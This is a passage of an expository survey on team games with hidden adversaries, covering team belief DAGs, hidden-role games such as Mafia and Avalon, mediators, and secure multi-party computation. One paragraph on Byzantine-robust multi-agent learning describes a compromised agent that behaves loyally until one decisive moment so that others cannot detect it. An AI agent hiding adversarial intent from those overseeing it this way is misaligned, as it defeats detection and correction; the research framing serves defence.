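This doesn't work for identical copies that can't tell whose turn it is, because the best path may require them to act differently. Hansen and colleagues proved that finding the best randomized strategy in this case is NP-hard, even with no opponent and no chance moves. In their proof, the forgetful player has to pick a random clause itself from a formula with *m* = 2 to the power *k* clauses. It chooses left or right 2*k* times and can't tell these decisions apart. Each pair of choices encodes one bit, with left-right counting as 0 and right-left as 1. Two equal choices in a pair end the game with a payoff of 0.

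Left-right and right-left are equally likely, however strongly the player favors one side. So if the game continues, every clause is equally likely. The player must then set the clause's variables without knowing which clause it is, and scores 1 for satisfying it. The player does best by choosing left half the time in the first stage, which gives a 1/*m* chance of reaching a clause. The best expected payoff is therefore 1/*m* if the formula is satisfiable and less otherwise.

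A hidden compromised member rules out this easy case even when the members can tell their turns apart, because the secret assignment of sides is a move by nature. In a team of ten with at most one compromised member, there are eleven possible assignments. A loyal member can rule out only the one in which it is compromised, so its actions have to work for the other ten. The payoffs are also no longer common, since a compromised member won't follow the path to the ending that is best for the team.

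Even if everyone knew who was compromised, the problem could still be hard. Suppose C is the opponent who picks the clause in the version of Koller and Megiddo's game described earlier. Nature makes no move, and A and B know that C is against them, but finding their best guarantee is NP-hard.

### Members who know nearly the same things

Many teams share some but not all of their information. Carminati and colleagues developed a method whose computing requirements depend on how much the members' information differs. They assume that everyone knows who is on which team and how many moves the players have made.

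Their example is a poker game in which two of the three players collude. An imaginary coordinator sees the bets but nobody's cards. The right action depends on the partner's card, so the coordinator issues a prescription, such as "bet with a king, and fold with anything else". The partner looks at its card and obeys. If it bets, the coordinator learns that it holds a king.

This coordinator has perfect recall because it uses only information that the whole team shares and will never lose. The partners can do without a real coordinator by drawing its complete strategy together before play. Each partner then works out privately what the coordinator would prescribe.

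The coordinator tracks a belief, which is a set of positions that the team can't tell apart using its common information. Carminati and colleagues find these sets by linking two positions at the same depth if they share an information set, or if positions that can follow from them do. Each group of positions connected by these links is a belief. After each prescription, the coordinator discards every position that the prescribed actions rule out. The remaining positions may then split into separate groups, and the coordinator learns which group contains the actual position.

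The result is an equivalent game with perfect recall, but it can be exponentially larger than the original. Much of this size is repetition, because many different histories lead to the same belief, and only the belief matters from then on. The team belief DAG stores each belief once. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a network of one-way links that never loops back on itself.) For each team, the number of links is at most

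|*H*| (*b* + 1)^(*k* + 1),

where |*H*| is the number of positions in the original tree and *b* is the largest number of actions at any information set.

The exponent depends on *k*, which Carminati and colleagues call the information complexity. Within a group of positions that the team's common information can't separate, each member has a most recent information set at each position. The largest number of different such sets in any one group is *k*. If all members always know the same things, *k* is 1. The factor (*b* + 1)^*k* appears because, for each of the *k* information sets, the team's plan either never reaches it or chooses one of at most *b* actions there.

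In four-player Texas hold'em with two teams of two, each player has one of 1,326 possible hands, so *k* is at most 2,652. This is tiny compared with the number of positions in the game, but still far too large an exponent for the bound to imply a practical solution.

Carminati and colleagues show that some growth of this kind is unavoidable, using a game based on a network of people, some of whom know each other. Each of two teammates draws a random number from 1 to *k* and names a person without seeing the other's number. To win, they must name the same person if their numbers match, and two people who know each other if their numbers differ. They can win every time only if the network contains *k* people who all know one another. The game's information complexity is at most 2*k*.

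Most theorists believe that no algorithm can find such a group in time equal to some function of *k* times a fixed power of the network's size. If they are right, no algorithm for team games can have a running time of that form either, so *b* can't be replaced by a constant in general. A stronger assumption, that solving 3SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, also rules out any algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than in proportion to *k*. However, *b* can be replaced by a constant when the coordinator remembers all the team's past actions. The bound is then proportional to 3^*k* |*H*| log |*A*|, where |*A*| is the number of different actions in the game.

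Carminati and colleagues tested the method on small poker and dice games. They solved the DAG with counterfactual regret minimization, an algorithm that plays the game against itself many times and shifts toward the actions that would have done better. They compared it with column generation, which starts with a few joint plans and repeatedly adds the best reply to the current solution. The table gives the time each algorithm took on games between a two-player team and one opponent, at an accuracy of 0.0001.

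| Game | Positions | *k* | Building the DAG | Solving it | Column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, 5 bets, 2 ranks, 3 suits | 1,299,005 | 4 | 18 s | 25 s | over 6 h |
| Liar's dice, four-sided dice | 524,225 | 8 | 1 min 3 s | 1 min 28 s | 3 h 19 min |
| Kuhn poker, 8 ranks | 8,401 | 16 | 1 min 6 s | 32 s | 0.3 s |
| Kuhn poker, 12 ranks | 33,001 | 24 | ran out of memory | – | 1.4 s |

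The DAG did far better than column generation when *k* was small, even in a game with more than a million positions, but far worse when *k* was large. Kuhn poker with eight ranks has only 8,401 positions, but the team's DAG has about 15.6 million links. The equivalent game without merged beliefs has about 618 million positions.

The method relies on the members' obedience. When a partner bets, the coordinator concludes that it holds a king, because a loyal partner would have folded anything else. A compromised partner might bet with a queen. Similarly, if A's instructions are to report the coin truthfully, the word "heads" leaves only one possible position when A is loyal. If A may be compromised, the coin could have landed either way. The beliefs then have to include positions that only disobedience could have produced, which can make them larger and leave more combinations of actions to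 consider. (Some hidden-role games do have fast solutions, but under different conditions.)

A compromised member can also work out the coordinator's prescriptions, since it took part in the draw before play. When its loyal partner bets, it learns that the partner has a king and can use this against the team. The DAG gives the value for a team whose draw stays secret from its adversary. A team with a compromised member may be unable to guarantee that much.

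## What changes when one member may secretly be an adversary?

In most of the team games discussed so far, everybody knows who is on which side. In a hidden-role game, chance assigns the sides at the start, and the loyal members don't learn the result. *Hidden-Role Games*, by Carminati and colleagues, gave the first general definition of these games and a standard for judging a plan.

The best-known example is Mafia, a party game that Dimitry Davidoff created in 1986. *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* (2026) describes it as a contest between a small informed minority and an uninformed majority. Each night the mafiosi confer in secret and eliminate a villager. Each day all surviving players vote to eliminate a suspect. The game ends when one side has nobody left.

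In the general definition, the game assigns players to sides at random from a known probability distribution. Every player learns its own side, and the compromised members also learn everybody else's. Members of a side share a payoff, and whatever one side gains the other loses. The definition doesn't cover games in which the compromised members are unsure about one another, which Carminati and colleagues leave as an open question. That uncertainty can't arise when there is only one compromised member, because it always knows that the rest are loyal.

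The players may also be able to talk between moves. Every message carries its true sender's name, and messages sent in the same round arrive together. With private communication, everyone can see that A has written to B, but only B can read the message. The loyal side sets the number of rounds of talk and the maximum message length. All players have unlimited computing power, so encryption can't make a public channel private.

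### Two versions of every player

Carminati and colleagues turn a hidden-role game into an ordinary team game by splitting each player in two. If one of A, B and C may be compromised, the new game has six players, with a loyal and a compromised version of each. Chance decides which version of each player acts. The sides are now fixed, with the three loyal versions playing against the three compromised ones.

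The loyal and compromised versions of A send messages under the same name, so B can't tell which version wrote a message. In the coin game with an unreliable A, for example, the loyal A reports the coin truthfully and the compromised A lies, so B could hear "heads" or "tails" from either one.

A joint plan assigns a strategy to the loyal version of each member. Its worth is the expected payoff when the compromised versions make the most damaging joint reply to it. The guaranteed value of the hidden-role game is the highest worth that plans can reach, or get arbitrarily close to, as the members use more rounds and longer messages.

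With several compromised members, we also have to decide how well they work together. In one form of the split game, each acts only on what it has seen itself. In the other, a single adversary sees everything they see and controls them all. The two forms are the same when only one member is compromised. A single adversary is a natural model of an intruder who has taken over several machines, while separate players may be a better model of traitors around a table. Even if the rules show all the compromised members the same things, private messages can leave them with different information. The choice of form also affects how hard the game is to solve.

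### Why the earlier standards don't fit

The coin game showed that a Nash equilibrium can leave a team well short of its best, and against an opponent it can leave the team with nothing. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with two loyal players, A and B, and a known opponent, C. Each picks a bit (0 or 1) without seeing the others' choices, and the team scores 1 if all three bits match and 0 otherwise. Suppose A and B both pick 1 while C picks 0. The team scores 0, and neither A nor B can improve the score alone, because if either one switches, their bits no longer match each other. C has no reason to switch either. Yet A and B could have guaranteed an expected score of 1/4 by each tossing a fair coin.

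With several compromised members, Nash equilibrium can also make a plan look safer than it is. It requires only that no compromised member can do more damage by changing its strategy alone, but two of them acting together might still ruin the plan.

Theorists who study teams with known sides often let the members coordinate in advance or talk during play. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) shows how much this can matter. In a four-player version of one of their games, an opponent picks a bit and a spy on the team sees it. The spy's two teammates must then both name that bit to score 1. If the members can communicate through a mediator during play, they always succeed. Otherwise the two teammates have to guess. As in the penalty kick, they succeed half the time with a shared draw and a quarter of the time without one.

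Carminati and colleagues reject both kinds of coordination as starting assumptions for hidden-role games, because players can't share a secret with only their teammates before the sides are drawn. If all five members of a team toss a secret coin before the sides are drawn at random, the compromised member will also know how it landed. If the loyal members alone saw the coin, they could already use it to recognize one another. The loyal members therefore start with only private coins and have to create any shared secret during play, in conversations that include the compromised member.

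### Who commits first

In a hidden-role game, it usually matters a great deal which side has to reveal its randomized strategy first. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that this order doesn't matter in an ordinary two-player zero-sum game.

If the adversary had to commit to a strategy first, the loyal side could look at that strategy, pick a long string of bits that a compromised member is very unlikely to send, and have every loyal member broadcast it in the opening round. For any strategy, there is a 100-bit string that a given compromised member sends with probability at most 1 in 2^100. Because all the messages arrive together, a compromised member can't copy the string in time, and failing to send it reveals that the member is compromised. Carminati and colleagues prove that with private communication, the loyal side could then do as well as if everyone's side had been public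 from the start.

If the loyal side commits first, the passphrase is part of a plan that the adversary knows, so the compromised member broadcasts it too.

In the coin game, the team's value depends on who commits first. Suppose A is compromised with probability 1/10 and may send B any message. If the compromised A commits first, say to answering "heads" or "tails" falsely, the loyal A and B can agree on "apple" for heads and "pear" for tails. B is always right when A is loyal, and can guess at random when it hears anything else. The team averages 0.9 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.95. If the loyal side commits first, the compromised A also knows the fruit code and can lie in it, so the team can guarantee only 0.9.

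Letting the adversary commit first would therefore remove the uncertainty about roles that the model is meant to capture.

Researchers who train teams of agents by trial and error have made a similar choice. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) randomly make each agent cooperative or adversarial, without telling the others. They assume that there is only one adversary, and the defenders' policy, which stays fixed during an attack, has to withstand the worst possible one. The agents use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs about who is adversarial. Li, Guo and colleagues argue that these beliefs eventually converge on the truth, after which the agents do at least as well as agents that rely only on their initial suspicions. That argument depends on the adversary eventually behaving differently from a loyal agent.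 If a compromised member acts loyally until one decisive moment, the others cannot detect it from its behavior until it is too late. Carminati and colleagues' standard takes such replies into account.

### The matching game

Carminati and colleagues work out how hidden roles affect a larger version of the game with three bits. One of five players is chosen at random to be compromised. All five then choose a bit at the same time, and the team scores 1 only if all five bits match. The compromised member therefore wants to be the odd one out, or at least wants the loyal members to disagree.

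Without communication, each of the four loyal members can choose its bit by tossing a fair coin. Whichever bit the compromised member picks, all four loyal bits match it with probability (1/2)^4, or 1/16.

No plan with private coins guarantees a chance of success above 1/16. Let *q*₁, *q*₂, *q*₃ and *q*₄ be the probabilities that the four loyal members pick 1. They all pick 1 with probability *q*₁*q*₂*q*₃*q*₄, and all pick 0 with probability (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)(1 − *q*₃)(1 − *q*₄). Each *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ) is at most 1/4, so the product of these two probabilities is at most (1/4)⁴ = 1/256. At least one of them is therefore at most 1/16, and the compromised member picks the corresponding bit.

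Public communication leaves the value at 1/16. If the members openly agree to pick 1, the compromised member picks 0. A subtler conversation might make some bits more likely than others, but afterward any randomness left in the members' choices comes from their separate private coins. The argument above then applies again, with each *q* now the probability given what everybody has heard. The compromised member can talk just as a loyal one would, work out which unanimous choice is less likely, and pick that bit.

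(This calculation could take the compromised member exponentially long. If its computing power is limited, the others can use encryption to set up private channels over the public one. *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* applies related cryptographic tools to Mafia with one mafioso and one detective, and gives the first provably optimal strategies for that case.)

Private communication raises the value to 1/6. The plan is easiest to describe with a mediator who privately recommends a bit to each player without knowing who is compromised. When most of the players are loyal, they can replace the mediator with private messages. If the mediator recommended the same bit to everyone, the compromised member would flip its own and the team would always lose. If it always gave one random player a different bit from the rest, the compromised member would obey and the team would still always lose.

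The mediator has to mix the two. It draws one of the 12 five-bit strings with at most one mismatched bit, all equally likely. Two of these are 00000 and 11111, five have a single 1, and five have a single 0. Suppose the compromised member is player 1 and its recommendation is 0. Six strings are possible:

| Strings | Number | The team wins if player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1 | obeys |
| 01111 | 1 | flips its bit |
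| 01000, 00100, 00010, 00001 | 4 | never |

In the last row the loyal members disagree, so the team loses whatever player 1 does. The team wins in exactly one case out of six, whether player 1 obeys or flips its bit. By symmetry, the same is true if player 1's recommendation is 1, or if another player is compromised. A string such as 01111 wins only if player 1 is compromised and disobeys.

To see that 1/6 is the most the team can guarantee, suppose the compromised member talks exactly as a loyal one would and works out which bit it would have picked if loyal. It then picks that bit with probability 1/6 and the other with probability 5/6. Consider the five bits that the players would choose if all were loyal:

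- If all five agree, the team wins only if the compromised member doesn't flip, which has probability 1/6.
- If exactly one bit is different, the team wins only if it belongs to the compromised member, who then flips it. The conversation has revealed nothing about who is compromised, so the probability is 1/5 × 5/6 = 1/6.
- If the bits split three to two, a single flip can't make them agree, and the team loses.

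The team's chance is therefore never more than 1/6, however cleverly it uses private messages.

If the sides were known, the four loyal members could secretly agree on a random bit and match the compromised member half the time. They could do this with private messages or with a shared draw before play. The values compare as follows:

| Available to the loyal members | Sides known | Sides hidden |
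|---|---|---|
| Private coins only | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Private coins and public messages | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Private coins and private messages | 1/2 | 1/6 |

When the loyal members can't talk privately, knowing who is compromised wouldn't help them, because they couldn't use the information. The relative benefit of private messages also grows quickly with the size of the team. With *n* players and hidden roles, the value is 1/(*n* + 1) with private communication and 1/2^(*n* − 1) without it. For ten players, these are 1/11 and 1/512.

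The results also depend on everyone choosing at the same time. Suppose the players choose one after another, still without seeing each other's bits, and can talk publicly in between. After player 1 has chosen, player 2 could announce a random bit for all the remaining loyal members to pick. If player 1 is the compromised member, it can no longer change its choice, and the other four match it half the time. The team therefore wins with probability at least 1/5 × 1/2 = 1/10 without any private messages.

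### Secrets handed out beforehand

Another example from Carminati and colleagues shows how valuable a small secret can be. Three players each receive a card face down. Two of the cards mark their holders as loyal, and the third marks the traitor. After a public discussion, all three players vote simultaneously to elect one player. If someone gets at least two votes, that player's side wins. Otherwise the traitor wins.

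The loyal players can win two times out of three by agreeing to always elect player 1. They can't do better, because the traitor can say whatever a loyal player would say. The loyal players then learn nothing from the discussion about who the traitor is, and anyone they elect has a one-in-three chance of being the traitor.

Now suppose one of the loyal cards is printed in red and the other in blue. The colors don't change the rules or the payoffs, but they let the loyal players win every time. Everybody announces a color, and the loyal players announce theirs truthfully. If the traitor says "red", two players have claimed red, so the loyal players elect the one who said "blue", and vice versa. If the traitor names neither color, the loyal players elect one of themselves by a rule agreed in advance. Their two votes are always a majority.

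The team only has to identify one loyal player, and it can do so because the two loyal players hold different colors. Not everyone learns who the traitor is under this plan. When two players claim red, the player with the blue card can't tell which of them is lying.

A secret distributed beforehand can therefore be extremely valuable, provided that only the loyal members receive it. In a card game where the deal also determines the sides, the dealer can easily arrange this. In a real team, someone would have to know who was loyal, or distribute the secrets before an attack and hope that an attacker who took control of a member didn't also get its secret. Ordinary passwords and digital signatures don't solve the problem, because they establish only which member sent a message, which the model already assumes is known, and not whether that member is loyal.

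The same effect appears in Avalon, a board game in which players choose teams to go on missions. The loyal side needs three of five missions to succeed, and a traitor on a mission can make it fail. In the basic five-player game with two traitors, Carminati and colleagues calculate that the loyal side wins with probability 3/10 under optimal play. Some versions add a loyal character called Merlin, who knows who the traitors are, but the traitors also win if they identify Merlin at the end. A traitor who plays the character Mordred is hidden from Merlin.

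If both traitors are Mordreds, Merlin learns nothing, and we might expect the role only to hurt the loyal side. The traitors could guess which of the three loyal players was Merlin and be right a third of the time, which would reduce the loyal side's chance to 3/10 × 2/3 = 1/5. The actual value is 5/18, or about 0.28. Merlin's card doesn't tell its holder anything about the traitors, but it distinguishes one loyal player from the others, as the colors did in the election. (The ordinary loyal cards in a typical Avalon deck do look different from one another. Players by convention don't make use of this.)

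### The price of hidden roles

Carminati and colleagues measure what a team loses by not knowing who is compromised. They divide the game's value when the sides are public by its value when the sides are hidden, and call this ratio the price of hidden roles. The ratio is meaningful only if the loyal side's payoff can never be negative.

A crude way for the loyal members to limit the loss is to act as if the most likely assignment of sides, which has some probability *q*, were the true one. They get what they would have got with the sides public if they are right, and at least 0 if they are wrong. So if they could win for certain with the sides public, they can guarantee at least *q* with the sides hidden, which means that hiding the sides reduces what they can guarantee by a factor of at most 1/*q*.

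In some games they can do no better. Suppose every player has to name the full set of compromised members at the same moment, and the team scores 1 if all the loyal members are right. With the sides public, this is trivial. With the sides hidden, the compromised members can talk as if they were loyal, so even a mediator would learn nothing from the discussion. The best it could do is tell everyone to name the most likely set, which is correct with probability *q*. The price is therefore exactly 1/*q*. (The formal theorem in *Hidden-Role Games* prints *q* itself, but its proof gives the reciprocal.)

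If exactly *k* of the *n* players are compromised, with all possible sets equally likely, 1/*q* is the number of such sets, "*n* choose *k*":

*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!).

One traitor among five can therefore worsen a team's result by up to a factor of 5. Two among five can worsen it by a factor of 10, and three among ten by a factor of 120.

*Efficient Learning in Team Games* (Carminati, 2025) states the theorem for all games with nonnegative payoffs. The later version in *Hidden-Role Games* adds two conditions: the loyal members must always be a majority, and they must be able to win for certain when the sides are public. The second condition matters when some assignments are more likely than others. Suppose A is compromised with probability 8/10, and B and C with probability 1/10 each. The team scores nothing if A is compromised, and otherwise scores 1 if both loyal members name the traitor.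 The team's value is 2/10 when the sides are public, but 1/10 when they are hidden, because a loyal A can't tell which of B and C is the traitor. The price is the ratio of these values, 2, which exceeds 1/*q* = 1.25.

Being unable to coordinate can hurt a team far more than not knowing who is compromised. In a three-player version of Celli and Gatti's game, an opponent picks one of 100 options, a spy sees the choice, and the spy's only teammate has to name it. The team always succeeds if the spy can report privately, but only one time in 100 otherwise. The ratio between these success rates grows without limit as options are added. In the games that the theorem covers, hiding one traitor among three players worsens the team's result by at most a factor of 3.

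These are all worst cases. Basilico and colleagues generated random games with known sides and compared teams that could share a secret draw with teams that couldn't. For three players, the average ratio approached about 1.15 as the number of actions grew. The price of hidden roles can also be well below its limit. It is 3/2 rather than 3 in the three-card election, and 10/3 rather than 10 in basic five-player Avalon, where the loyal side would be certain to win if everyone knew the sides. Adding a Merlin who can see both traitors brings the price down to 1, because the loyal side then wins with probability 2/3 whether the sides are public or hidden. If they are public, the traitors can still guess which of the three loyal players is Merlin and be right a third of the time. Carminati and colleagues calculate the same value for hidden sides.

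## When can a team with a hidden adversary compute its best plan?

Carminati and colleagues proved that a fast algorithm can find the guaranteed value of some hidden-role games exactly. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The number of players stays fixed as the game grows.
- Every pair of members can exchange private messages, and any member can broadcast to the whole team. Messages arrive in the next round and carry their sender's true name.
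- The adversary is coordinated, so one mind controls all the compromised members.
- Fewer than half of the members are compromised, however chance assigns the sides.

This result is surprising because team games are usually hard to solve even when everybody knows the sides, and private messages add an unlimited number of possible conversations to a finite game. The proof first gives the team a mediator whom everyone knows to be loyal, then shows that the members can replace the mediator with private messages.

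### A game between the mediator and the adversary

With a mediator, the team's best plan has a simple form. At every step, each loyal member privately reports what it has just seen. The mediator remembers all the reports and sends every member a recommended action, which the loyal members follow. Compromised members get recommendations too, because the mediator may not know who they are. This leaves a two-player game between the mediator, which makes all the decisions for the loyal members, and the adversary, which makes them for the compromised ones.

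In the coin game with an unreliable A, chance decides whether A is loyal and then flips the coin. A loyal A reports the coin truthfully. If A is compromised, the adversary looks at the coin and then reports heads, reports tails or stays silent. The mediator sees only the report and tells B what to call. This two-player game has 29 positions, compared with 15 if A can't send messages. Its value is the larger of 1 − *p* and 1/2, as before.

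In a longer game, the adversary's lies must be consistent with each other. A compromised member can report only what a loyal member might have seen, given its own earlier reports and the actions the mediator recommended to it. Any other report, or silence, would expose it immediately.

This restriction keeps the new game from growing too large. Let |*H*| be the number of positions in the original tree and *k* the largest number of members that may be compromised. Each compromised member's false story has to match some path through the original tree, so it has at most |*H*| stories to choose from. A position in the new game consists of a position in the original game and one story for each compromised member. Carminati and colleagues therefore get a game with at most

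|*H*|^(*k* + 1)

positions. If the original tree has 1,000 positions, the limit is a million with one compromised member, a billion with two and a trillion with three. The method is fast in the theorist's sense only because *k* is fixed.

The mediator remembers every report, and the adversary pools everything the compromised members learn, so both remaining players have perfect recall. Linear programming can therefore solve the game quickly, relative to its size. An ordinary team's imaginary coordinator forgets information, whereas the mediator has heard from every member. Unlike a team that simply pools its information, the mediator also accounts for the fact that the adversary may have invented any report.

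Memory makes a similar difference when every player has its own interests. Zhang and Sandholm's *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) studies how a mediator can steer such players to the best possible equilibrium. A fast algorithm can find that equilibrium if the mediator can receive messages, remember them and pass information between players. The problem is NP-hard for the usual forms of correlated equilibrium, in which the mediator can't do these things. Zhang and Sandholm attribute the difficulty to the mediator's imperfect recall.

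A team with a real mediator doesn't need a loyal majority to compute its best plan. Carminati and colleagues assume a compromised minority throughout their analysis of private communication, but their proofs for games with a mediator never use that assumption. If a trusted program supervises four agents and one intruder controls three of them, the team can still compute its best plan from a game with at most |*H*|⁴ positions, although the plan may not guarantee much.

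### Why honest reports are enough

A team might use a more complicated plan, with codes, passwords and long conversations between members. The revelation principle shows that the team can do just as well with honest reports and recommendations.

In the proof, the mediator simulates the members' whole conversation. It runs a copy of each member, and each copy follows the loyal strategy from the old plan. When a member reports an observation, the mediator passes it to that member's copy. The copies then exchange whatever messages the old plan calls for. When a copy chooses an action, the mediator recommends that action to the real member. If everyone is loyal, the new plan leads to the same results as the old one.

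The new plan also gives the adversary no new way to do damage. Suppose that under the old plan A and B used the fruit code, with "apple" for heads and "pear" for tails. Under the new plan, a compromised A might report tails when the coin shows heads. It could have had the same effect under the old plan by running a private copy of its own loyal strategy, giving it tails as input, and sending the copy's output, "pear". A could also have treated any action the copy then chose as a recommendation and decided whether to follow it.

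Every attack on the new plan has the same results as some attack on the old plan, so the new plan guarantees at least as much. A compromised member can run a copy of its loyal strategy only because the adversary knows the team's plan, which the definition of the guaranteed value assumes.

The principle also makes games easier to analyze by hand, because people can study a finite game between the mediator and the adversary instead of considering every possible conversation. In the matching game, for example, the mediator only has to choose which bit to recommend to each player.

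### Replacing the mediator with private messages

Many teams have no member whom everyone can trust. Rabin and Ben-Or (1989), in *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Multiparty Protocols with Honest Majority*, proved that players with private channels and a broadcast channel can carry out any computation on their private information if a majority of them are honest. In this method, called secure multi-party computation, each player supplies an input and learns its own output, but nothing else about the others' inputs. The method is secure even against an adversary with unlimited computing power, because it doesn't depend on codes that such an adversary could break.

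The main tool is secret sharing. Suppose three players, one of whom may be compromised, want to store the number 4 without any of them knowing it. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by 11. A dealer picks a random line that has the value 4 at *x* = 0, such as 4 + 3*x*, and gives the players its values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3 as their shares, which are 7, 10 and 2. Any two players can work out the line and recover the 4. A single player learns nothing, because for every possible secret, exactly one line fits that player's share. With up to *k* compromised members, the dealer uses a random polynomial of degree *k*, which any *k* + 1 shares determine.

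The players can also calculate with numbers that none of them knows. To add two shared numbers, each player adds its own two shares. Multiplication is harder because the product of two lines is a parabola, so the players have to exchange messages to get back to shares on a line. Any computation can be built from additions and multiplications, so the players can compute a mediator's recommendations without seeing each other's reports.

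A compromised member might lie about its share. The three points would then no longer lie on a line, but the loyal players couldn't tell which point was false. Rabin and Ben-Or solved this with a method they call information checking. A player who holds a share *s* also receives a random number *y*, and a second player receives two numbers, *b* and *c*, chosen so that

*c* = *s* + *by*.

When the first player reveals *s* and *y*, the second checks the equation. To pass off a different share, the first player would have to guess, without knowing *b*, the one value of *y* that fits it. Its chance of success is 1 in *p* − 1, where *p* is a large prime that replaces 11. The second player learns nothing about *s* before then, because every possible share fits *b* and *c* for some value of *y*.

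The dealer may be compromised too and might hand out checks that don't work, so it must supply many checks for each share. The player who holds the share asks to see a random half of them, and the second player later accepts the share if it passes any of the others. With 40 checks, the chance that the 20 revealed are all good and the 20 still hidden are all bad is at most about one in 138 billion.

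A mediator also has to remember what has happened, and its memory would reveal too much if any one member held it. Carminati and colleagues therefore divide the memory into shares among the members between steps. At each step, the members' joint computation reconstructs the memory, combines it with the new reports, sends each member its recommendation, and divides the updated memory into new shares. The compromised members can still lie in their reports, as they could to a real mediator, but except with a tiny probability, they can't read the loyal members' reports, change the recommendations or stop the computation. The team's guaranteed value is therefore exactly the same as with a real mediator, and the members can get as close to it as they like.

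This step requires a loyal majority. The loyal members must be able to recover a secret by themselves, because compromised members may withhold their shares, and the compromised members must not be able to recover it by themselves. If two of four members are compromised, no way of dividing the secret meets both requirements. If any two shares are enough to recover it, the two compromised members can read it, and if recovery takes three, they can block it.

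A team cannot guarantee even a fair coin toss when half its players may be compromised. Cleve's *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* proved in 1986 that the compromised players can bias the result of any *r*-round procedure by an amount of order 1/*r*, as Beimel, Omri and Orlov describe in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority*. With an honest majority, the possible error falls exponentially as the players do more work.

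Game theorists have found the same threshold in a setting where some players are malicious and others may collude for their own gain. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) reports that players with a broadcast channel can replace a mediator by talking among themselves, to within any small error, if these two groups together make up less than half of the players. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) shows that if the two groups make up half or more, a mediator can achieve some equilibria that talk alone can't. (If fewer than a third of a team's members are compromised, the team doesn't even need a broadcast channel, because the members can use private messages to agree on what each of them announced.)

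Cramer (1998), in *Efficient Multiparty Computations with Dishonest Minority*, found that one part of Rabin and Ben-Or's method isn't secure against an adversary that decides during the computation which players to take over. Cramer gives a more efficient replacement that is secure if such an adversary controls only a minority of the players. Hidden-role games avoid the problem because the sides are fixed at random at the start, but an intruder who breaks into one machine after another would be such an adversary.

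Replacing a mediator could also require a very long conversation before each move in a big game. The main theorem in *Hidden-Role Games* states that the number of rounds grows only as a power of the logarithm of the tree's size. But the formal version in the appendix allows the number to grow with the size of the mediator's program, which may be as large as a fixed power of |*H*|^*k*.

### Exactly one compromised member

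The conditions are easier to meet when exactly one member is compromised. A lone traitor counts as coordinated because it has no partners, and the loyal members are a majority in any team of three or more. The game between the mediator and the adversary has at most |*H*|² positions.

The team's guaranteed value then also equals its payoff in the best communication equilibrium, a concept Françoise Forges and Roger Myerson developed in 1986. In such an equilibrium, players who may have different interests talk privately to a mediator whose strategy is fixed, and no player can gain by lying to the mediator or ignoring its recommendations.

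The two values agree when the team has one compromised member. In any communication equilibrium, that member can't gain by changing its strategy, so it is already doing as much damage as it can, and the team can guarantee the payoff it gets. Conversely, von Stengel and Koller's theorem about teams with a single opponent implies that the plan with the highest guarantee is part of an equilibrium. With two compromised members, the first half of the argument fails, because an equilibrium rules out only what each could gain by changing its strategy alone, not what they could gain by changing strategies together.

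Zhang and Sandholm's algorithm therefore gives a second way to compute the value when only one member is compromised, although Carminati and colleagues expect it to be slower than solving their two-player game directly. Zhang and Sandholm also consider players who can refuse to report but can't lie, as if every report had to come with proof. The linear program is then much smaller, with a size almost proportional to that of the original game.

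Proof would also improve the team's result in the coin game. If A were compromised, it could do no better than stay silent, and B would then guess correctly half the time. The team could guarantee 1 − *p*/2, which is 0.95 instead of 0.9 when *p* is 1/10.

### Solving Avalon

Carminati and colleagues tested their method on Avalon with five and six players. The full game is far too large to write down. Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues calculated in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (2019) that the five-player version has at least 10^56 information sets, while chess has about 10^47 positions. They trained a program, DeepRole, by having it play against itself, and it did better than human players both as a teammate and as an opponent. But DeepRole doesn't take part in discussions, and its algorithm provably reaches an equilibrium only in two-player zero-sum games. Carminati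 and colleagues' mediator turns Avalon into such a game.

The theorem also requires a coordinated adversary, but the traitors in Avalon are separate people. In these versions, however, they know who the other traitors are. The loyal players can also follow the mediator's choice of mission and outvote the traitors, so the traitors have nothing useful to tell each other. Carminati and colleagues prove that acting as a single coordinated player wouldn't help them.

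They then removed choices that can't affect the game's value. For example, once a mission has succeeded, the mediator can keep choosing from the same group for later missions of the same size or smaller. A traitor who let the first mission succeed gains nothing by making a later one fail, because the mediator would then act as if the first had failed. In the five-player game, we can also assume that both two-person missions succeed, so the loyal side needs only one success in the other three missions, which have three people each.

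This makes the five-player game without special roles simple enough to solve by hand. Five players can form ten trios, and only one trio is entirely loyal. The traitors make every other trio fail, so the mediator has three guesses and the loyal side wins with probability 3/10.

With Merlin, the loyal side can always complete three missions. Merlin tells the mediator which three players are loyal, and each of the two traitors may also claim to be Merlin and name a false trio. The mediator tries the named trios in random order, sends two of a trio's members when a mission needs only two players, and switches to the next trio only when a mission fails. At most two missions can fail, because at most two of the trios are false. The traitors learn nothing about who Merlin is, so they guess correctly a third of the time and the loyal side wins with probability 2/3.

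The other versions are harder. The table gives the loyal side's exact chance of winning when players can communicate privately. Percival is a loyal character who sees Merlin and a traitor called Morgana, but doesn't know which is which.

| Special roles | Five players | Six players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/10 | 1/3 |
| Merlin | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Merlin and one Mordred | 731/1,782 (about 0.41) | 6,543/12,464 (about 0.52) |
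| Merlin and two Mordreds | 5/18 (about 0.28) | 99/340 (about 0.29) |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival and Morgana | 67/120 (about 0.56) | too large to solve |

The first two rows match values that Paul Christiano worked out by hand in 2018. In the five-player game, adding a single Mordred lowers the chance that three missions succeed to 67 percent, because Merlin can then see only one of the traitors. When three missions do succeed, the traitors identify Merlin 39 percent of the time instead of 33 percent, because the choice of missions reveals some of what Merlin knows.

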